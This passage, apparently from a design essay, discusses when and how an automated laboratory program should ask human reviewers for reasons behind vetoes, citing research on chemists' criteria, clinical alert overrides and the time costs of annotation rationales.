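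The researchers then trained two kinds of statistical model to predict each chemist's selections and checked which properties the models relied on. The chemists reported an average of 8.1 criteria, while the models needed only 2.1 or 1.6, depending on the kind. Both kinds tended to find the same criteria, but these were not systematically related to the ones the chemists reported. One chemist named several criteria but not size, even though size best predicted that chemist's selections and the screen displayed each molecule's heavy-atom count.

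The models might have been unable to detect more than two criteria. To check this, Kutchukian and colleagues tested them on simulated chemists that followed known rules but chose wrongly 5% of the time. The models correctly identified up to four criteria.

The study may still understate how well the chemists knew their own criteria. Before the selection began, the researchers removed molecules with poor solubility, undesirable chemical groups or unsuitable physical properties. A chemist who always rejects insoluble molecules could truthfully list solubility as a criterion, but no model could have detected it in this set. The questionnaire also covered thousands of selections at once, whereas a laboratory reviewer explains one veto at a time. One chemist wrote down a list of features beforehand, consulted it throughout, and did select molecules by those features, though several other criteria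 the chemist reported had no detectable effect.

These results apply best to vetoes about scientific value, where a reviewer also judges how promising something looks. They apply less to vetoes made because a salt is reserved or a glovebox is full, since the reviewer can check those facts and someone else can confirm them.

### Reasons that close the form

Hospitals have far more records of reasons given on forms. When a doctor prescribes two drugs that interact, the software may show a warning and require a reason for overriding it. In *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, Slight, Seger and colleagues (2013) compared such reasons with the patients' records for 496 overrides. These came from the 62 prescribers who overrode warnings most often in a group of primary care practices, so the sample isn't typical of all doctors.

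The most common reason was "will monitor as recommended", at 44%. The researchers followed up 121 of these overrides that they considered appropriate and found that the monitoring had taken place in only 43 (35.5%). Prescribers who said they would adjust the dose did so in 21 of 35 cases. The reasons may still have been true when the doctors entered them, because a doctor might intend to order a test and then forget.

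*Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts*, which covers more than four million overrides in two Saudi hospitals, shows clearer signs that staff entered whatever was convenient. In 43.3% of the overrides, the reason was "physician approved override", which identifies who made the decision but not why. Another 37.7% had no reason. Staff typed a reason in less than 0.5% of cases, and 68% of those entries were meaningless, such as "CCCC".

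A code list may also omit the real objection. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* describes a warning about high blood pressure in patients with kidney disease. Every override code except "other" described what the doctor would do next, such as repeating the measurement or reviewing the chart. In free-text comments, doctors gave reasons the codes didn't cover, including that they disagreed with the recommendation or that the patient couldn't tolerate the drug. Yet only 11% of overrides were coded "other", so a low share of "other" doesn't show that a list is complete.

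*Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, a review of 23 studies, found that stock reasons such as "patient tolerated before" recur across different types of warning. The review's percentages probably don't apply to laboratories, because a doctor has to dismiss the warning to continue with a prescription and gives a reason for going ahead, whereas a laboratory reviewer is stopping an experiment. But if the form accepts any code, some reviewers will probably choose whichever is easiest to select.

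### Testing a reason on other proposals

If the stated reason is the real one, the reviewer should also veto other proposals with the same problem. For this test to be fair, reviewers should give their reason before they see the problems flagged by the program, because someone who sees "suspected problem: heated solvent" might just agree. In a randomised experiment on classifying images, Buck, Knehr and colleagues (2025) found in *Revealing the AI's Reasoning in Human-in-the-Loop Systems* that people who saw an AI's explanation gave feedback that more closely resembled the AI's reasoning.

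The designer can then check the reason in four steps:

1. Record which of the waiting proposals the reviewer should reject if the reason is correct.
2. Submit one version of the vetoed experiment that breaks only the named constraint, and another that repairs only that constraint.
3. Show the same proposals to a second reviewer who hasn't seen the first reviewer's answers.
4. Track how often reviewers choose "other" and each of the most common codes.

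For the electrolyte, the version that breaks only A still heats the flammable solvent to 80 °C, but uses an ordinary salt, a short glovebox session and a new composition. The version that repairs only A is the original recipe at 25 °C. If the reviewer makes no mistakes, the two answers have these meanings:

| Breaks only A | Repairs only A | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Veto | Approval | A was the whole objection |
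| Veto | Veto | A applies, but so does something else |
| Approval | Veto | A was not the objection |
| Approval | Approval | The reviewer objects to A only in combination with something else, or to the total of several drawbacks |

The answers are less conclusive if the reviewer can make mistakes. Suppose that 80% of stated reasons are correct and that the reviewer answers 5% of follow-ups wrongly. If the reviewer approved the version that breaks only A, the probability that A was the reason that applied would fall from 80% to 17%. A veto would raise it to 99%.

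As with any hypothetical follow-up, approving that version wouldn't authorise anyone to run it. The program should also keep the safety rule until a person agrees to remove it.

If the stated reason may be too broad, the program can change one detail within the category. It might ask about a non-flammable solvent at 80 °C, and approval would show that the reviewer doesn't object to heat in general. It might then ask about the flammable solvent at 50 °C, and approval would show that the limit is above 50 °C.

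When two reviewers judge the same proposals, whether they make the same decisions matters more than whether they give the same reason. In the job-applicant experiment, participants and outsiders agreed closely about the reasons for liking the applicant, and both groups were wrong. Two chemists with similar training could likewise agree on a plausible but wrong reason. If they make the same decisions but give different reasons, at least one of the reasons is probably incomplete or wrong.

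Reviewers may also share a criterion but apply it differently. In the Novartis study, chemists often relied on the same properties but preferred different values, such as fused or separate rings. At least three quarters of them agreed on only 8% of the molecules, and most of that agreement was about which molecules to reject. A laboratory program should therefore store the reviewer's name with each reason, and shouldn't assume that two reviewers have the same temperature limit.

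Resubmitting a few old proposals to the same reviewer also helps. Kutchukian and colleagues did this with 227 molecules, and the chemists' repeated selections had an average similarity of 0.52 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.28 between different chemists. If a reviewer often reverses their own decisions, even an accurate reason won't predict all of them.

Tracking the codes takes none of the reviewer's time. A rise in "other" suggests that the list is missing a constraint. A rise in "safety" could mean that the proposals have become more dangerous, or that reviewers have started to use it as a default. The program can check how many of the vetoed proposals break a listed safety constraint. If reviewers cite "safety" for 60% of vetoes but only 20% of the vetoed proposals break one, they are either overusing the code or seeing hazards that aren't on the list. The designer can also change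 the order of the codes for a few weeks. If reviewers choose "safety" less often when it is no longer at the top, some of them were probably choosing it for its position, as the shoppers did with the stockings.

### When a reason predicts no better than chance

Suppose the reviewer blames the heated solvent for the electrolyte veto and then judges 40 more proposals. They veto ten, and the program sorts the decisions by whether each proposal breaks A or B:

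| Proposals | Number | Vetoes | Veto rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heat a flammable solvent (break A) | 16 | 4 | 25% |
| Do not | 24 | 6 | 25% |
| Use the reserved salt (break B) | 12 | 9 | 75% |
| Do not | 28 | 1 | 4% |

The reviewer is no more likely to veto a proposal that breaks A than one that doesn't, so the stated reason hasn't helped predict these decisions.

Counting correct predictions could hide this, because the reason's 55% accuracy seems slightly better than tossing a coin. The reason predicts 16 vetoes and 24 approvals, and 22 of those predictions are correct (four vetoes and 18 approvals). The program would also have been right 22 times on average if it had picked 16 proposals at random and predicted vetoes only for those, and 30 times if it had predicted approval every time. It is better to compare the veto rates.

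Twelve approvals are also too many for carelessness to explain. A reviewer who applied A but overlooked it 5% of the time would have approved about one of the 16 heated recipes. The program can therefore reject A as a firm rule. It can't rule out that the reviewer mildly dislikes heating, because there are so few decisions that the margin of error for the difference between the two veto rates is about 27 percentage points.

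The reserved salt (constraint B) explains the vetoes much better, so the reviewer may have objected to it all along, much as the Novartis chemist selected molecules by size without listing size as a criterion. But the program found this pattern by searching the results, and if it checks enough constraints, one will seem to fit by luck. It should test B on new proposals, starting with a recipe that violates only B and a rejected recipe changed only to satisfy B.

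### Keeping the veto when the reason fails

A veto can be right even if the stated reason for it is wrong. Nisbett and Wilson, citing the philosopher Michael Polanyi, acknowledge that people can make fine distinctions they can't explain. Xu and colleagues' case for yes-or-no labels rests on the same kind of knowledge. If the form requires a reason for such a judgement, an experienced chemist may choose a code that doesn't fit, which makes the record of what the chemist knew less accurate than the veto alone would have been.

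A person can have a reason for a decision even when they don't state it. One of the Novartis chemists reported sometimes trusting a "gut feeling", but a model could predict that chemist's selections, and Kutchukian and colleagues suggest that the feeling may have come from unconscious learning. *Extracting medicinal chemistry intuition via preference machine learning* describes how hard it is to capture chemists' judgement in explicit rules or simple scores. In the override study by Slight and colleagues, doctors chose "other" without explanation in 80 cases, and the researchers found a possible reason in the patient's notes for 70 of them.

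None of this shows that unexplained judgements are usually good. Prejudice can be as consistent as expertise, and Kutchukian and colleagues didn't measure whether the selected molecules led to better drugs. But a reviewer has the authority to stop an experiment without proving that it should be stopped, and if a program ignored poorly explained vetoes, reviewers would have a reason to invent better explanations.

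The program should therefore store the veto and its reason separately. If the reviewer names A and then approves the version that breaks only A, the program can set aside the reason but keep the original experiment blocked. If the reviewer makes no errors, this rules out A, and the probabilities rise to 0.47 for B, 0.47 for C (the glovebox hours) and 0.24 for D (the repeated composition). If the reason was "safety", someone should also look for a hazard that the reviewer may have sensed but misidentified.

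The form should list "I can't say why" separately from "other", because "other" means that the reviewer has a reason that isn't on the list. The program can treat "I can't say why" as a veto with no stated reason and use it to train a rejection model.

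## What reasons cost the reviewer and when to ask for them

Giving even an accurate reason takes time the reviewer could have spent on the next proposal. Published measurements range from two extra seconds to half an hour. They come from people labelling text, not reviewing experiments, and all predate 2025. They are more useful for identifying what makes a reason slow to give than for predicting how long a chemist would need.

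### From two seconds to half an hour

In *ER-TEST*, Joshi, Chan and colleagues (2022) timed workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small tasks. The workers decided whether short film reviews were positive or negative, and some also highlighted the words that supported their answer. A decision alone took 141 seconds on average, while a decision with highlighting took 263 seconds, 87% longer.

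*LEAN-LIFE* (Lee, Khanna and colleagues, 2020) found a similar increase with a tool that lets people explain a label by selecting nearby phrases or typing a sentence. Labelling and explaining an item took twice as long as labelling it alone.

McDonnell, Lease and colleagues (2016), in *Why Is That Relevant?*, found that requiring a reason added almost no time. Their workers judged whether web pages were relevant to a search, and some had to paste in two or three sentences from the page as a reason. Workers who had completed at least 20 tasks took 29 seconds with the excerpt and 27 without it.

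*ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019) reports the longest times. People marked all the evidence in a document for a given answer, which took five minutes for a film review, 21 for a Wikipedia text and 31 for a clinical trial report, even though medical professionals marked the trial reports. DeYoung and colleagues hadn't expected the Wikipedia texts to take so long, so they had set the pay too low.

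### What makes a reason slow

Part of the difference comes from how much evidence the person has to find. When annotators had to mark all the evidence, they marked about 19% of each film review, compared with 7% in the original data. For the clinical trial reports, which were about six times as long as the reviews, the share rose from 1.4% to 4.5%.

A laboratory makes the same choice when it designs a form that requires either the decisive reason or every reason. A reviewer who spots a flammable solvent at 80 °C can veto the electrolyte without reading further. To list every objection, the reviewer must also check the salt, the glovebox hours and the composition.

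Someone who has just made a decision may already have the reason ready. *Annotator Rationales for Labeling Tasks in Crowdsourcing* (Kutlu, McDonnell and colleagues, 2020) analyses the web-page experiment further and suggests that experienced workers do the same thinking whether or not they have to supply an excerpt, because they must find the relevant passage anyway and pasting it in takes little extra effort.

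That can't be the whole explanation. In the film-review test, highlighting added 122 seconds for workers who had just chosen the label themselves. Workers who were given an already labeled review took only 110 seconds to read and highlight it.

Practice probably accounts for some of the gap. The 178 workers in the film-review test averaged about ten items each, while McDonnell and colleagues' figures are for people who had done at least twice as many. New workers took noticeably longer when they had to give an excerpt, but the times with and without an excerpt converged over the first 20 tasks.

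Those experienced workers were 8% of the total but did about half of the judging. Slower workers may have left because the pay wasn't worth their time, so Kutlu and colleagues followed the experienced workers from their first task and found that the same people got faster. But this doesn't show that the people who left would have become equally fast.

The time needed to give a reason also depends on the type of reason. Kutlu and colleagues contrast their result with a 2007 study by Zaidan, Eisner and Piatko, in which giving reasons doubled the annotation time. Those annotators had to highlight several words and phrases in each film review, enough to make a convincing case. The annotators, one of the researchers and two students, may also have been more careful than paid workers.

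This suggests that a laboratory reviewer could mark "80 °C" in a few seconds right after a veto, while writing out a rule with its exceptions could easily double the review time. The designer should time a few dozen real vetoes before relying on either estimate.

### Explaining old decisions or making new ones

Joshi and colleagues also asked which use of the workers' time produced the best models. From 200 timed reviews, they estimated that in 48 hours workers could label 1,229 new reviews, label and explain 657 new reviews, or explain 1,556 reviews that already had labels. They then trained models on data sets of the corresponding sizes, starting from 1,000 labelled reviews.

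When time was short, explaining existing labels worked best. On reviews from other sources, such as restaurant and product reviews, 30 minutes spent explaining existing labels did about as well as 24 hours spent on new labels, with or without explanations. New labels became more useful as the available time increased.

A harder test used groups of film reviews that differed by small changes in meaning, and counted a group as correct only if the model got every version right. The table shows the percentage of correct groups. The model trained on the first 1,000 reviews alone scored 71.8%.

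| Use of the time | 10 minutes | 48 hours |
|---|---|---|
| New labels | 68.2% | 77.1% |
| New labels with explanations | 65.0% | 78.7% |
| Explanations of existing labels | 73.8% | 73.4% |

After 48 hours, the 657 explained labels did at least as well as nearly twice as many unexplained ones. The difference is about as large as the variation between training runs, so it doesn't show that explanations were better. In a third set of tests, which used simple artificial sentences, no option was consistently best.

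Lee and colleagues got a clearer result. They gave both methods the same annotation time, so the model without explanations had twice as many labelled items, but the model with explanations still did better on all three tasks. Their program turned each explanation into a rule and used it to label more text. A laboratory could benefit in the same way if its program turned "no flammable solvent above 40 °C" into a rule and applied it to every recipe it had not yet proposed.

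Someone in a laboratory has to approve or reject every proposal, so the laboratory can't save time by making fewer decisions. It can only choose whether to explain them. Explaining them is closest to explaining existing labels, the option that did best when time was short.

### When a reason pays for itself

A reason is worth asking for if it saves more later review time and wasted experiments than it takes to give:

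n × r + w × e > c

Here c is the time it takes to give a reason, n is the number of later vetoes the reason prevents, and r is the time each of those reviews would have taken. Similarly, w is the number of wasted experiments the reason prevents, and e is the staff time each would have used. An inaccurate reason may prevent nothing, so n and w should be averages that include inaccurate reasons.

In a hypothetical campaign with 2,000 proposals, reviewing each one for 60 seconds takes about 33 hours. If the reviewer vetoes 400 proposals and spends 45 seconds explaining each veto, the explanations add five hours, or 15%. Each vetoed proposal takes 75% longer to review, but only one proposal in five is vetoed.

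The 15% applies only if the reasons don't prevent any vetoes. Suppose the laboratory needs 1,600 approved experiments, however many proposals that takes. Asking for reasons then reduces total review time if it cuts the number of vetoes from 400 to 228 or fewer. If giving a reason took only five seconds, a cut to 369 would be enough.

Reasons can also save laboratory time. The laboratory never runs a vetoed experiment, but if the program misinterprets the veto, the laboratory may run weaker recipes in place of good ones. If each experiment takes a technician two hours, preventing three wasted experiments out of 1,600 would save more time than the five hours spent giving reasons.

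Giving a reason for a single veto can save surprisingly little time. After a bare veto of the electrolyte, the program's best single repair is to fix the heated solvent, which leaves a 65% chance of another veto. If the reviewer instead checked A, B, C and D in order and named the first that applied, the program could repair that one, and the chance of another veto would average 33%. The reason therefore saves about a third of a review, or 19 seconds, on the next proposal. It has to help with at least two more similar proposals to justify the 45 seconds spent giving it.

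Asking for a reason looks better when the alternative is to submit follow-up proposals. Two follow-ups at 60 seconds each would take two minutes of the reviewer's time to identify one constraint the reviewer applied.

Reasons are usually more useful early in a campaign, because they can influence more proposals. The need for them should then decline, much as COBOL's requests for labels did. A reason about a lasting hazard is also more useful than one about a salt that is unavailable until next week.

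Some benefits of recording reasons are hard to foresee. In a pilot study, McDonnell and colleagues found that the official relevance judgements for their web pages differed from those of both the paid workers and one of the researchers. The official data contained no reasons, so they could not work out why, and they switched to a different set of judgements for the main study. A laboratory that recorded no reasons could have similar trouble years later when trying to decide whether an old veto still applied.

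### When rejecting takes more work than approving

If the form requires a reason for every veto but none for an approval, approving is easier. A reviewer who is sure that an experiment is dangerous will still reject it, but one who is unsure may approve it to avoid writing a reason, especially at the end of a long list.

Suppose that a wrong approval would later take up three minutes of the reviewer's time, and a wrong veto one minute. If both decisions take a single click, the reviewer saves time on average by vetoing any experiment with more than a 25% chance of being unacceptable. If giving a reason adds 45 seconds to every veto, that threshold rises to 44%, and the reviewer would now approve experiments with a 30% or 40% chance of being unacceptable.

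If a wrong approval loses three hours and a wrong veto loses one, the threshold would rise only from 25% to 25.3% if the reviewer counted the laboratory's full losses. The danger arises because the reviewer has to spend time giving the reason, while other people bear most of the consequences of a bad experiment.

The labelling studies can't show how often this happens, because their workers had to give a reason whichever answer they chose. In the hospitals discussed earlier, only going ahead required extra work.

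A laboratory could measure the effect by requiring reasons in some weeks and making them optional in others. With 1,000 proposals under each rule and a veto rate of about 20%, the margin of error for the difference would be about 3.5 percentage points. If the veto rate fell by more than that when reasons were required, it would be a warning sign. The proposals might also have improved, so a second reviewer could then check a sample of the approvals.

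A one-click code would reduce the risk, because it takes five seconds and would raise the threshold in the example only to 27%. The form could also make the reason optional, so that a reviewer in a hurry can still reject the experiment.

The system could also apply the veto at once and ask for the reason at the end of the session. The screen should then show the original proposal again, to guard against choice blindness. Delaying the question doesn't reduce the total work, so a reviewer with twenty explanations waiting may still be tempted to approve the next proposal.

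The designer can also require the same effort for approvals. A 45-second explanation for each of the 1,600 approvals would add 20 hours, which is hard to justify. A five-second code for all 2,000 decisions would add less than three hours. For an approval, the reviewer might choose between "no concerns" and the constraint that came closest to causing a veto. That would help the program distinguish problems the reviewer considered acceptable from those they never noticed.

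There is some evidence that asking for reasons on both sides makes people more careful. When McDonnell and colleagues required an excerpt for every judgement, the accuracy of a single worker rose from 65% to 80%, before anyone used the excerpts. In the data that Kutlu and colleagues could still analyse, accuracy rose for both new and experienced workers. But these workers were anonymous and paid by the task, so they could earn more by clicking quickly. A chemist who already reads every proposal closely has less room to improve.

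### Codes, standing rules and drafted reasons

A reviewer can give a code quickly only if the right one is easy to find. *Supporting Annotators with Affordances for Efficiently Labeling Conversational Data* (Henley and Piorkowski, 2024) tested a labelling screen that puts definitions beside the choices, shows an earlier item with the same label on request, and hides labels that can't apply. The ten people who compared it with a spreadsheet reported less mental effort with the new screen and took no longer.

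Definitions and earlier examples would suit a laboratory form. Hiding codes is riskier, because a list limited to the constraints already detected would reveal the program's inferences before the reviewer answers and omit any hazard the program had missed. The full list should therefore stay visible.

A reviewer can avoid repeating a reason by stating it once as a general rule. Joshi and colleagues tried something similar by replacing the highlights on individual reviews with ready-made lists of words that express feelings. On reviews from other sources, the lists often worked about as well as individual highlights. On the artificial sentences, most models trained with the lists did worse than a model trained without explanations, perhaps because the lists were too general. A laboratory rule such as "this salt is reserved until 1 March" is more precise and could replace a dozen identical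 reasons.

A language model could also draft a reason for the reviewer to confirm. In the closest measurement from these studies, McDonnell and colleagues showed workers another person's judgement and supporting excerpt, and asked them to confirm or change the judgement and say why. Experienced workers took 26 seconds, compared with 29 for making a judgement and finding an excerpt themselves.

A draft saved very little time when the reason was only an excerpt, but it could save much more when the reviewer would otherwise have to write a sentence. If checking a draft takes ten seconds, and 30% of drafts are wrong and need a new reason that takes 45 seconds to write, the average is 23.5 seconds per reason. That would reduce the time spent on explanations in the campaign from five hours to 2.6.

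Accuracy is a bigger concern than time. The second group of workers corrected 82% of the wrong judgements and changed none of the correct ones, but they had to explain why they agreed, which a reviewer with a "confirm" button doesn't have to do. Buck and colleagues found that people's feedback shifts towards an AI's explanation, which suggests that reviewers may accept a plausible draft too easily.

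It would be safer if the reviewer chose a code first and the model then drafted the details. The program could also withhold the draft for a random tenth of vetoes. If reviewers cite "safety" much more often when they see a draft, the drafts are probably influencing their answers.

### Always asking or never asking

The table compares four policies for the imaginary campaign. It assumes that 120 of the 400 vetoes are unclear or might concern safety, that a full reason takes 45 seconds and that a code takes five.

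| Policy | Added time | Share of review time |
|---|---|---|
| Never ask | None | 0% |
| Ask for a full reason after every veto | 5 hours | 15% |
| Ask only after the 120 unclear or safety-related vetoes | 1.5 hours | 4.5% |
| Ask for a code every time, and a full reason for those 120 | 2.1 hours | 6% |

Never asking the reviewer for reasons is reasonable when a rejection model is enough and the program can easily replace a rejected experiment. It works badly if the rules change or the vetoes concern safety.

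Always asking for reasons suits the start of a campaign, when the program's list of candidate constraints is most likely to be incomplete. It also suits rare, important decisions. The US Code of Federal Regulations (2020) applies this policy to institutional review boards, the committees that approve or refuse research on people. Under 45 CFR 46.109, a board that disapproves a study must state its reasons in writing and let the investigator respond in person or in writing.

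The eCFR, the online edition of the same code, has a matching requirement for studies regulated by the Food and Drug Administration. If a board refuses a study that would use an exception to informed consent, it must also send its reasons to the sponsor.

A board that has already discussed a study can write down its reason for rejecting it with little effort. The investigator may have spent months preparing the study, and can use the reason to correct a misunderstanding or redesign the research. A laboratory reviewer who rejects 400 computer-generated recipes has less need to explain each rejection, because each recipe took almost no effort to generate. The case for a written reason and a chance to reply is much stronger if a colleague designed the proposal.

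The paragraph on disapproval requires a board to give reasons for refusing a study but not for approving one, so refusing takes more writing. The board can also list the changes it would need before approving the study. A laboratory can give its reviewers the same option by letting them edit the experiment.

### Asking only when the veto is unclear

For a long campaign with many similar proposals, it seems best to ask for reasons selectively. Joshi and colleagues' film-review study offers some support for this. They explained only 5% of the training reviews and compared ways of choosing which ones to explain. The best method was to choose reviews where no words stood out strongly in the model's own explanation of its decision.

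Explaining those reviews gave 96.5% accuracy on a separate set of long film reviews, compared with 92.4% for explaining a random 5% and 89.8% for no explanations. Explaining every training review gave 95.5%. Choosing the reviews whose labels the model predicted with the least confidence worked less well, particularly when Joshi and colleagues explained half of the data. This suggests asking the reviewer for a reason when the program can't identify the reason itself, even if it could have predicted the veto.

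The evidence has limits. Each figure is an average of only three training runs, and explaining 15% or 50% of the reviews often gave worse results than explaining 5%. On the artificial sentences, explanations helped only when every review had one.

The number of suspects is a rough guide to whether a veto is unclear. Four suspects may leave little doubt if one has a probability of 97%, while two equally likely suspects leave a lot. An empty suspect set is small but should always lead to a question. A laboratory could start by asking for a full reason when any of these conditions holds:

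- no suspect has a probability of at least 90%
- a safety constraint has a probability above 5%
- the suspect set is empty

After the first veto of the electrolyte, the program would ask for a reason, because the probability that the reviewer objected to the heated solvent is 0.61 and that objection concerns safety. It would not ask if earlier decisions had already ruled out the solvent and raised the probability for the reserved salt to 0.93. But if the reviewer errs 5% of the time, approval of another heated recipe still leaves the solvent with a probability of 0.12, so the program should ask.

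These conditions can't detect every missing reason. If the real cause is a recalled batch of solvent, the program may attribute the veto to the salt with high confidence and never request a reason. It should therefore also request reasons for a random tenth of the remaining vetoes, which in the example would add 28 reasons and 21 minutes. If many of those reasons contradict the program's explanations, the designer should lower the threshold for requesting a reason and look for missing constraints.

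Reviewers may also learn which proposals lead to questions. If they must explain every veto of a possible hazard, vetoing takes more work than approving in the cases where a careless approval would do the most harm. For those proposals, the form should also require a short confirmation before an approval, and should let the reviewer enter a veto first and explain it later.
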